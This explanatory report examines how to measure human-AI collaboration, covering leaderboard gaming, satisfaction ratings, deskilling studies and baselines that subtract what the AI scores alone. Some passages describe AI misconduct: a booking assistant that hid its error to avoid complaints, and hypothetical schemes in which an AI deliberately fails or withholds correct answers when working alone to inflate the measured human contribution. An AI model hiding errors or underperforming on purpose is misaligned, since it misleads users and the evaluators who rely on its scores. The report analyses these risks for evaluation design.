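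They also tested whether a preference model of the kind used in training would favour disempowering answers, as the users' raw ratings seemed to. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answers. Picking answers this way neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones by much. The preference model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it did not favour disempowering answers.

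### Leaderboards built on votes

Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena, turns a form of user satisfaction into a public score that developers compete for. Its operators and critics disagree about how much this competition distorts the results.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard in April 2025, but the operators complained that Meta should have made clearer that this version was customized "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model dropped to fifth place when the leaderboard applied its "Style Control", which tries to separate an answer's content from its presentation (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*). Some of the model's appeal apparently came from length and formatting rather than substance.

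In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on the site before publishing a score for one of them. Meta tested 27 before the release of Llama 4. Because each score depends partly on luck, the highest of many tends to be too high, which is an example of regressional Goodhart.

To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.)

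Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them was statistical noise. It also rejected the paper's simulation, which had suggested gains of about 100 points from private testing, saying the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. Arena estimated that a developer who tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in after the release. It added that any developer could test several versions and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

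The estimates differ widely. On the usual scale for such scores, a lead of 11 points means winning about 52% of votes against a rival, while a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%. The paper describes its simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena's figure seems more credible for the effect of luck alone. But attributing the gap between two identical copies to noise does not answer the complaint that noise can be exploited.

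Arena has since changed its rules. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, published by Arena, explains that developers may still test several versions privately. But under the policy Arena updated in April 2026, a model tested before release has only a preliminary score until it collects enough new votes. This corrects well for luck, because a version that scored well only by chance will score lower when new visitors judge it.

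New votes do not correct the score when a developer has chosen or trained a version to suit voters' tastes. If visitors like long, cheerful answers, the next few thousand visitors will probably like them too, and the score will stay high. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on data from the site raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, but had limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 fixed questions, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

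Arena also disputes that suiting voters' tastes is a fault. Under its earlier name, LMArena, it argued that when testing helps developers "optimize for millions of people's preferences", "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable if the leaderboard claims only to show which answers people prefer. But Arena has also worked on separating tone and formatting from the rest of a preference, which would be unnecessary if every preference were equally good evidence of quality. For someone choosing an AI to work with, a vote on a single answer is only a rough guide to how a longer collaboration would go.

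### What satisfaction can tell an evaluator

Ratings are informative, especially about serious failures. OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". In the Hanabi experiment, people gave the lowest ratings to the AI that moved at random. They were much better at telling an incompetent partner from a competent one than at ranking the competent ones by results.

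Satisfaction also affects whether people use a tool. Suppose one assistant raises the score by 20 points on each task but is so irritating that people use it for only 40% of their work. Another adds 12 points and people use it for 90%. Averaged over all their work, the first assistant adds 8 points and the second adds 10.8. A laboratory test that makes everyone use the assistant would wrongly favor the first.

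An evaluator can account for satisfaction's effect on use without scoring satisfaction itself. She can offer people the assistant, let them ignore it, and score all their work, including the tasks they did without it. An irritating assistant then loses points because people abandon it. A pleasant or sycophantic assistant may be used more, but its score rises only if the additional use improves the work. This method requires an objective way to score the work, which is seldom available for personal advice, such as how to handle a quarrel with a friend.

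People may also value a pleasant working day even if it doesn't improve the result. An evaluator who thinks this matters can report satisfaction next to the team score instead of adding the two together. A manager could then see that one assistant lowers accuracy by three points but makes the work much more enjoyable, and decide whether that is worthwhile.

Low ratings are probably more useful than high ones, since a complaint gives an evaluator a particular session to investigate. But a developer who trains a model to minimize complaints is again training it on satisfaction. In the booking experiment, the assistant avoided complaints by hiding the error, which a real traveller would not have discovered until she reached the airport.

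## Loss of unaided skill that session scores do not show

A team score measures only how well a person does with the AI, even if an evaluator checks it against the truth. If working with the AI makes her worse at doing the task alone, the loss appears when she next works without it, after the evaluator has recorded the score.

Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and its user accepts every answer. Her unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 60% over ten sessions because she lacks practice.

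| | At the start | After ten sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy (H) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| AI-alone score (A) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Team score (T) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Uplift (T − H) | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Expected score if the AI is unavailable for 5% of tasks | 0.9425 | 0.9325 |

The team score stays the same, but uplift more than doubles because the baseline is now a less able person. A vendor who remeasured H after ten sessions could truthfully advertise a bigger benefit.

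Including the times when the AI is unavailable makes the score only slightly more sensitive to this loss. The expected score is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × H, so a 20-point fall in H lowers it by one point. An evaluator would have to score about 9,000 tasks at the start and another 9,000 at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Testing the user without the AI would take about 80 tasks each time. The average also doesn't show when the mistakes happen. If the AI is down for 18 days in a row during a year, the user makes twice as many mistakes on those days as she once would have.

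### Losing a skill, never learning it, and losing the ability to check

An evaluator can detect that a person has lost a skill by comparing her unaided score with her earlier one. This does not work for a beginner, whose unaided score might rise from 0.30 to 0.40 when she learns with an AI but would have reached 0.60 without it. To detect that shortfall, the evaluator also needs a group that learns without the AI.

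Checking an AI's work is a separate skill from doing the work unaided. Someone who can write a sound program may still miss a subtle error in one that an AI wrote. To measure this skill, an evaluator has to give people work that contains known errors and a good reason to look for them. Otherwise the evaluator could mistake a sensible decision not to check for a lack of skill.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organization whose staff and automated checker both look for errors. The organization decides how much staff practice to pay for. In their numerical illustration, an organization with the least informative checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With the most informative checker, it catches 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when the checker first fails, because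 the organization has stopped paying for routine practice. Retraining starts at once, and the difference shrinks to 6 points within ten periods.

The percentages depend on parameters that Gan and Gan chose. But the organization in their model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, because human skill prevents fewer errors when the checker is good. Weak reserves of skill are therefore not necessarily a sign of neglect.

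### Pupils and programmers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on learning, in which nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with one of two chatbots based on GPT-4, or with none. According to the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers assigned whole classes to each group and ran four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without any help.

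"GPT Base" worked much like ChatGPT. "GPT Tutor" had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes in its instructions, which told it to give hints rather than answers. Students without a chatbot had their notes and textbook. The scores below for the chatbot groups add the estimated effects to the average of the group without AI:

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.28 | 0.32 |
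| GPT Base | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no clear effect on exam scores.

An evaluator who saw only the practice scores would rank both chatbots above no AI. She would correctly prefer GPT Tutor, the safer of the two, to GPT Base. But GPT Tutor had the solutions, while GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time. A current model that solved every problem could probably get the best practice score by giving students the answers.

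The researchers think students used GPT Base as a "crutch", and students' most common message was a request for the answer. The tool's mistakes do not seem to be the main reason it did harm, since exam scores fell about as much on topics where it often reasoned wrongly as on topics where it seldom did. The students did not notice that they had learned less, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem. Because the exam came straight after practice, the experiment cannot show how long the harm lasted.

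In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library none of them had used. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

All 26 programmers with the assistant finished the second task, as did 22 of the 26 without it. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. On the 27-point quiz, programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, about three quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the tested skill closest to checking an AI's code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, against one) and had to work out the causes themselves.

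Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by six patterns of use. Four people had the assistant write all the code and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. It would be hard to tell these groups apart from a score for the finished program. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better scorers may have been more curious or more able.

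The study lasted about an hour, the quiz followed immediately, and the participants did not need Trio for their jobs. They were also told to finish as fast as they could, which probably discouraged learning. But Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than the chat assistant they studied, because agents leave the person even less to do.

### Mixed results from later trials

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized experiments on mathematics and reading. In one, participants solved 12 problems with or without AI, then continued without it. Those who had used AI did better at first, but then solved fewer problems and skipped more than those who had not. They had more likely lost patience than skill, because people do not forget fractions over 12 problems. The screening may also explain part of the difference. The researchers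 removed people who could not do basic fractions, but some participants with AI could have passed by letting it answer.

Other trials found no harm or even a benefit. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay in a supervised room. Students with AI did better on an unaided test straight afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. They had spent less of their time writing and more reading and looking things up. The advantage lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

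In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants looked for the root cause of a problem, some of them with AI, and then answered follow-up questions without it. Having had AI did not detectably harm anyone's answers, and it modestly improved those of less educated participants. But the questions were about the task they had just done, so participants may have remembered what the AI told them without getting better at such problems.

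Two studies compare assisted and unaided performance. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, gave people puzzles from Connect Four and Othello, first with an assistant that knew the best next move and then without it. The assistant had no reliable effect on unaided play overall, but people who scored higher with it tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31). Those who explained their thinking to the assistant did better alone later, and those who asked it for the move did worse. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. In both studies people chose how much help to ask for, and weaker players may have asked for more.

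An AI that replaces the practice people learn from therefore seems likely to hold them back, while one that explains may help. The school experiment is the best evidence that the form of help matters, because the researchers, not the students, chose which chatbot each class used. But almost all of these trials lasted hours or days.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a much longer period, the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, on a commercial mathematics platform. It compares problems that students could easily give to a chatbot with problems they could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both study time and learning. The study is not a randomized experiment, and some of the researchers work for the platform's owner.

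### Doctors before and after AI

The main evidence that experienced people lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Some clinics use an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced such a system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

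The study measured the outcome that matters, how well doctors do without the AI after getting used to it, but it did not randomly assign patients or periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the published criticism. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although one would expect them to if the doctors had become less skilled.

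Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
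|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each procedure, because three inexperienced doctors with low detection rates did very few procedures in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors had also gained more than a year of experience by then.

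These results do not flatly contradict the Polish ones. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Any loss may therefore come from a habit that wears off after doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a doctor who gives up AI, but less so for a hospital whose system fails suddenly.

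AI might also help new doctors learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

### Testing developers before and after

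Kulveit and colleagues sketch a pilot that would measure learning as well as results. Developers would work on real issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, from open-source projects on GitHub. The pilot would have four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person working with an AI in real time, and a person and an AI taking turns, for example with the AI writing a draft and the person editing it later.

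The evaluators would record how many issues developers resolved in each condition, how long this took, how well tests covered the code and whether reviewers accepted it. They would also record whether developers were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. To measure skill, they would test each developer without AI on a separate set of problems before and after the session.

This design would produce H, A and T from the same kind of work. The group working alone would also show how much people improve through practice. Suppose that group goes from 0.50 to 0.58 on the separate problems, while the group with the AI goes from 0.50 to 0.53. A vendor could say that its users improved by 3 points, but they improved by 5 points less than they would have without the product.

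The pilot would probably detect only large effects. Suppose each developer tries ten separate problems before the session and ten afterwards, and solves about half. With 25 developers in each condition, the evaluators would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18 percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference, they would need more than 300 developers in each condition. Some of the separate problems would have to be AI-written changes with known bugs, to test whether developers can still check an AI's work.

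### How long to wait

One session is too short to detect gradual loss. If the user in the first example loses 2 points per session, an evaluator would need about 6,500 unaided tasks before the first session and another 6,500 after it to detect the change. If the evaluator waits until all ten sessions are over, 80 tasks before and 80 after would be enough.

Follow-up on learning should last at least a few weeks, since the students' advantage in the essay experiment had already shrunk after one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a trial by Barcaui in which students who had studied with AI scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

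For experienced people, several months seems a reasonable minimum. Gan and Gan cite American rules that suggest how quickly regulators expect a skill to fade. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter and take an operating test every year. These rules are only a rough guide, because mental skills and skills that demand accuracy tend to fade faster than physical ones.

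The timing of the test also matters. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a multi-week study in which people's accuracy right after using AI declined from week to week, while their accuracy before each session did not detectably improve. A test right after a session may partly measure tiredness or reluctance to go on alone. An evaluator could test people right after a session and again before the next one, and count a loss as lost skill only if it appears in both tests.

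### How a system could game the test

A developer could raise unaided scores by having the assistant drill users on the kind of problem in the test. In the school experiment, each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. This design is sensible when nobody has a reason to cheat, but if a public benchmark used it, developers would know exactly what to drill. Evaluators could instead take problems from work that appeared after the assistant's release, and include some that need the same skill in an unfamiliar form.

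A developer could also protect skill by withholding help. An assistant that refuses every request leaves users as skilled as they would have been without it, so on a test of users' skill alone it would beat a very useful assistant that lowered their scores by a point or two. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants that restrict answers have prevented skill loss but have not yet made users more skilled than people who had no AI. It instead tests giving users feedback that leads them to hand less of their thinking to the assistant.

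In one large trial, such an assistant may have added little to students' learning. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, randomly assigned year groups in 18 Tennessee middle schools to practise mathematics on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gives hints but not answers. Over two years, these students' scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year more than those of students in ordinary remedial lessons. Practice on the same website without the AI has produced similar gains. The typical student messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. A developer could report the gain as proof that its tutor teaches, though the exercises alone may have produced it. To tell, evaluators would need a group that does the same exercises without the tutor.

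Participants can also invalidate an unaided test by using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings. Unaided tests therefore need supervision or screen recordings. Otherwise, the people who depend most on the AI may appear to have lost no skill.

### Skills that are not worth keeping

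Some skills may not be worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because a programmer can quickly look up forgotten syntax, and they expect such details to matter less as AI tools spread.

Suppose the user in the first example could keep her accuracy at 0.80 by doing some tasks by hand, where her chance of a right answer is 0.80 instead of 0.95. Keeping the skill adds only 0.01 to the average score, so it is worthwhile only if she needs to practise on fewer than about one task in 15. If a mistake made while the AI is down does five times as much harm as any other, practising on up to one task in three is worthwhile. Practice on old or simulated cases would take time but cause no mistakes in real work. Gan and Gan accept such replacements, provided that someone checks that people learn from them.

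Letting people lose a skill is reasonable when AI failures are rare and cause little harm, or when another system or a few specialists can take over. It also helps if people can relearn the skill quickly. Retraining that starts after a failure comes too late for the first cases. Gan and Gan calculate that if training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose 10% of their skill in each, an organization must start with 37% more skill than it needs. In their illustration, guaranteeing that staff catch at least half of all errors during any failure adds about 15% to costs with the best of three checkers and nothing with the two weaker ones.

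Letting a skill go is harder to justify if people need it to judge the AI's work. A programmer can forget syntax and still recognize a bad design, but someone who never learned to debug may be unable to tell that the AI's program is wrong.

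## Subtracting what the AI can do alone

A team score can stay high, or even rise, while the person contributes less. An obvious fix is to subtract the AI-alone score (A) from the team score (T), so that a developer gets no credit for work the AI could have done alone. The difference, T − A, is a useful measurement but a poor target, because a developer can increase it by lowering A as well as by raising T.

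### A production function for teams

Haupt and Brynjolfsson borrow an idea from economics, where a production function gives the output that a firm gets from its capital and labour. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page writes the performance of a team that uses model i as

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

where K is the budget of tokens or computing power and L is the number of minutes of human time. Three values of this function serve as baselines. The human-alone score H is f(0, L), the AI-alone score A is f(K, 0), and the team score T is f(K, L).

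The page also asks evaluators to report the value of an extra minute of human time, ∂f/∂L, and of an extra token, ∂f/∂K. T − A is the value of all the human minutes added together, which can differ a lot from the value of the last one. Suppose the AI scores 0.70 alone and the team scores

T = 0.70 + 0.20 × L / (L + 10)

After 30 minutes T is 0.85, so the person has added 15 points, or half a point per minute on average. But one more minute would add only about an eighth of a point. A manager deciding whether people should spend less time on each task needs that marginal figure.

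An evaluator can estimate this curve by randomly assigning people different amounts of time. The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes measuring what an additional hour of human work adds and how this changes as new models come out. It calls the result a strong proxy for wages.

### Three systems and four scores

Suppose people who score 0.60 alone work with three different systems:

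| System | A | T | Uplift (T − H) | Synergy | T − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Z | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

The team score and uplift both rank Z first, although the person adds nothing to Z's performance. These two scores always give the same ranking when H is the same for every system. Synergy and T − A both rank Y first, although Y's team gets 15 tasks in 100 wrong, three times as many as Z alone.

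No score in the table puts X first, nor does a weighted sum of T and T − A. If an evaluator ranks the systems by T + w(T − A), Z comes first when w is below two thirds and Y when it is above. She could select X by setting a minimum, such as taking the largest T − A among teams that score at least 0.90. But Z working alone makes fewer mistakes than a person working with X, and it takes nobody's time. Someone who prefers X must want the person involved for another reason, such as that the person might notice a kind of error that the test left out.

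Real models show a similar pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 professionals did consulting, management and data-analysis tasks with one of 13 models. According to Ide and Talamàs, larger models scored higher alone, but the scores of people working with them stayed comparatively flat. T − A therefore shrank as the models improved, and a buyer who chose by T − A would have favoured the weaker models.

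Theory suggests that synergy can also favour mediocre AI. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a person who combines her own evidence with an AI's. Above a certain level of AI precision, the AI alone does at least as well as the team. As a multiple of the person's own precision, this level is

[(2b − 1) + √((2b − 1)² + 8bλ)] / (4bλ)

where b represents her trust in the AI and λ represents how much their evidence overlaps. With b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the AI alone catches up with the team when it is about 1.6 times as precise as the person. For the same values, the team's lead over its better member is largest when the AI is exactly as precise as she is. A developer rewarded for synergy would then want an AI no better than its user.

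Uplift has the opposite bias, since people gained most from AIs that outperformed them in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

### What an extra unit of human work is worth

Economists call the output gained from one more unit of labour its marginal product. Ide and Talamàs show that this equals T − A if the person and the AI attempt every problem together. Adding a person to an AI that was working alone raises expected output on each problem from A to T.

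The value of human time is higher if the AI goes first and passes on only the problems it cannot solve. When A is 0.90, each machine passes on one problem in ten, so a person with time for one problem can serve ten machines. In general, she can serve 1/(1 − A) machines and adds T − A to the output of each, so the value of her time is (T − A)/(1 − A), the formula described earlier. It equals 0.20 for X, 0.50 for Y and zero for Z.

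This calculation assumes that computing power is plentiful, every problem gets equal time, all the people have the same abilities, nobody can tell beforehand who will be able to solve a problem, and the AI can detect its own failures. The last assumption matters most for today's assistants, which often give wrong answers confidently. If the person must check every answer for failures, she can no longer serve ten machines, and T − A is probably closer to what her time is worth.

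Even under these assumptions, a person should take the AI's failures only if she solves them more often than she solves new problems. Someone with H = 0.60 solves 60% of new problems but only half of Y's failures, and a smaller share of X's. If there is plenty of other work, she would produce more working alone on new problems than joining any of the three teams. T − A does not reflect this because it leaves out H.

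T − A can also shrink whether human work is becoming more or less valuable. The following figures come from putting a number into an example that Ide and Talamàs use in a proof:

| | A | T | T − A | Value of human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.33 |
| First possible upgrade | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 0.36 |
| Second possible upgrade | 0.695 | 0.790 | 0.095 | 0.31 |

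Both upgrades roughly halve the human contribution. The first raises the value of human time because most of the problems the AI newly solves are ones the person could not have solved either. With the second, the AI newly solves fewer of those problems and more of the ones she used to solve.

This effect depends on how well the partners can combine partial knowledge. Suppose a problem requires both statistics, which the AI knows better, and law, which the person knows better. If they can always combine the two, improving the AI's knowledge of law lowers the value of the person's time, because the AI takes over only problems the two could already solve together. If they cannot, the same improvement may free her from problems she would have failed to solve.

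### Weakening the AI to widen the gap

Now suppose Z's developer earns more when T − A is larger. It could try to make the person more useful, but with A at 0.95 she can add at most 5 points. Making the AI worse offers much more:

| Change to Z | A | T | T − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Fails 20 more tasks in 100, but only when working alone | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Withholds 20 right answers at random from everyone | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
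| Withholds 20 right answers that the person can work out | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

In the first scheme, the AI might stop and ask a question whenever it seems to be working alone, then fail because nobody replies. Users lose nothing, but the reported human contribution is false. In the second, the person works out 60% of the withheld answers herself, so she really contributes 12 points, but the team makes 8 more mistakes per 100 tasks than before. The third scheme leaves the result unchanged but makes her spend time on 20 tasks that the AI could have done.

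Switching to the formula for the value of human time does not remove the incentive, because that measure rises from zero to 0.48 in the second scheme and to 0.80 in the other two. The team score and uplift do not reward any of these schemes.

There is no sign that developers have done this, and no prominent leaderboard yet ranks systems by T − A. Weakening a main product would also be expensive for a company that sells AI for unsupervised work. A special version for the test would cost much less, and Meta has already entered a customized model in a vote-based leaderboard.

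An evaluator cannot treat a low solo score, A, as proof of sabotage. Kulveit and colleagues want AI systems to ask clarifying questions, and a system that does so will score badly if nobody answers. Wongchamcharoen and colleagues studied AI models advising a weaker model and found that a model with a lower solo score can be the better helper.

### What an independent baseline would prevent

An independent evaluator could measure A instead of accepting the developer's figure. She could give the AI the same materials as the team and answer any question with a standard reply such as "use your best judgement". This would make the first scheme harder, though an AI might still recognize the standard reply. Independent testing would not stop the other two, because the AI withholds the same answers no matter who runs the test.

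She would also have to choose the software around the model. MBABench 2.0, whose results were published alongside Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, is a set of 101 tasks in which AI builds financial models in spreadsheets. OpenAI's Astra passed 15.8% of them in the coding tool Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. A developer who wanted a low baseline would choose ChatGPT, so an evaluator should try several set-ups and subtract the best score.

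T − A also depends on the AI's computing budget. METR (2026) argues that a score at one fixed level of spending is unsatisfactory if performance keeps improving as spending rises. Suppose an AI scores 0.80 on $2 of computing and gains 0.02 each time its budget doubles. A person whose half hour costs $30 raises the score to 0.88. T − A is 0.08 if the AI's budget stays at $2, but zero if the AI working alone gets the team's full $32, because it would then also score 0.88.

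METR's proposed "expenditure horizon" removes the need to choose one budget. METR (2026) defines it as the amount of money at which human and AI effort achieve the same progress. To find it, an evaluator must measure how the AI's results improve with spending and estimate how much progress a little more spending on human labour would buy. It compares humans alone with AI alone, but an evaluator could compare human-AI teams with AI alone at equal cost in a similar way.

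An evaluator could defeat all three schemes by subtracting the best score that any AI achieves alone on the same tasks. If that score is 0.95, Z's developer gains nothing by withholding answers. But subtracting the same number from every team's score leaves the ranking unchanged, so Z comes first again. Using a different baseline for each system could change the ranking, but developers can influence those baselines.

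Using the same baseline for every team is still useful for deciding whether a task needs a person. The best AI scores 0.95 alone. Relative to that, the teams score −0.03, −0.10 and zero, so none of them does better than the best AI alone.

The difference also contains the random errors of both scores. If X's evaluator uses 100 tasks for the team and another 100 for the AI, the margin of error around the 2-point difference is about 8 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, she would need about 3,200 tasks for each, or fewer if both do the same tasks. Picking the largest of many such differences will also favour systems that had a lucky team score and an unlucky solo score.

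### Tasks built to defeat the AI alone

A benchmark can protect the baseline by using tasks on which the AI alone already scores close to zero, so a developer gains almost nothing by weakening the AI's solo performance. Luo and colleagues did this in CentaurEval, the programming benchmark introduced earlier.

The researchers started with ordinary algorithms and added complications they expected AI to handle badly, such as vague requirements, technical diagrams, poorly documented old code and business-specific rules. They also added tedious or unfamiliar parts so that people would benefit from help. This produced 45 task templates for software development, machine learning and data science. When the researchers tested three leading models on the final templates, all three failed every trial on 42 of the 45.

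The 45 participants made 90 attempts with GitHub Copilot and 90 without it, while the AI worked alone on a fixed set of 450 tasks made from the same templates. These are the pass rates, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the AI working alone:

| Difficulty | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.3% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Medium | 0.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Hard | 0% | 6.7% | 23.3% |
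| All | 0.67% | 18.89% | 31.11% |

The overall gain from adding AI to people is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The results for each difficulty level are less certain, since people succeeded at the hard tasks in only 2 of 30 attempts without AI and 7 of 30 with it.

The AI alone used about 0.5 million tokens per task, while the teams used 2.2 million. This difference probably explains little of the gap in pass rates. Even with ten attempts at each task, Claude Sonnet 4 solved only 3.11% of them at least once. In another condition, a researcher fixed procedural failures without hinting at the solution, which raised the AI's pass rate to 2.89% and lowered T − A only from 30.4 to 28.2 points.

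Requiring a solution to pass every test makes more difference. If scores instead measure the share of tests passed, the AI scored 19% alone and 30% with its procedural failures fixed, people alone scored 34%, and teams scored 50%. The AI was therefore often partway to a solution, and with procedural help it was not far behind unaided people.

T − A also gives the person credit for successes that depended on the AI's ideas. In a questionnaire, 51% of participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested. Luo and colleagues call the human-AI relationship "co-reasoning", which describes these cases better than saying that humans supply the strategy and the AI writes the code.

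The study left out o3 and GPT-5, two of the strongest models available in July 2025 or soon afterwards, because Copilot's agent mode did not support them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the need for collaboration depends on the model, and they released the 450 tasks so that others could test new models. There appears to be no published result for a 2026 model, but coding agents have improved so much that the AI-alone score is probably far higher now. A current model that passed more than 31.11% of the tasks alone would beat the 2025 teams, but researchers would need new participants to measure what people add to it.

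Luo and colleagues hope the benchmark can track the boundary between what AI does alone and what it does with people. Repeating the test on the same tasks would do this. Replacing each task once an AI can solve it alone would keep the AI-only baseline low, but the benchmark would then always show a large human contribution, even if tasks that AI can't solve alone had become very rare in real work.

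### Tasks the AI can already do alone

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. Their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark scores each model only on tasks it has solved alone with all the facts. The solo score on these tasks is 100% by construction, so T − A can never be positive. The benchmark measures how much of its solo ability the model retains when working with a difficult teammate.

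The 240 tasks cover eight aspects of teamwork, such as resisting unsafe pressure, sharing information and handling conflict. The model does each task alone, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, then in a team where one teammate causes trouble. That teammate's lines are scripted, and AI judges label the tested model's messages to determine which line comes next. The other teammates are AI models, so no human takes part.

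All 18 models passed fewer tasks when the teammate caused trouble, by 20 to 47 percentage points. The effect was largest on the conflict tasks, in which the model must divide resources with someone. Flagship models found the best division in 100% of runs alone, 84% with a cooperative teammate and 14% with one who applied pressure and threatened to leave. The runs with a cooperative teammate help separate the difficulty of working in a team from the difficulty of working with this teammate. The pass rates exaggerate the harm, though, since the deals made under pressure still achieved 95% of the best joint value on average.

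Using scripted teammates makes the test easy to repeat and prevents a developer from bringing in talented people as teammates. But a script cannot learn, lose a skill or become careless. An AI that asks for missing facts and refuses unsafe shortcuts would probably be a better partner for a person too, but the score doesn't measure what that person would contribute.

The solo test also determines which tasks count toward each model's score. GPT-6 Astra is scored on 238 tasks and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on only 129. The researchers estimated how every model would have scored on the same tasks and found little change, so these differences do not seem to bias the current ranking.

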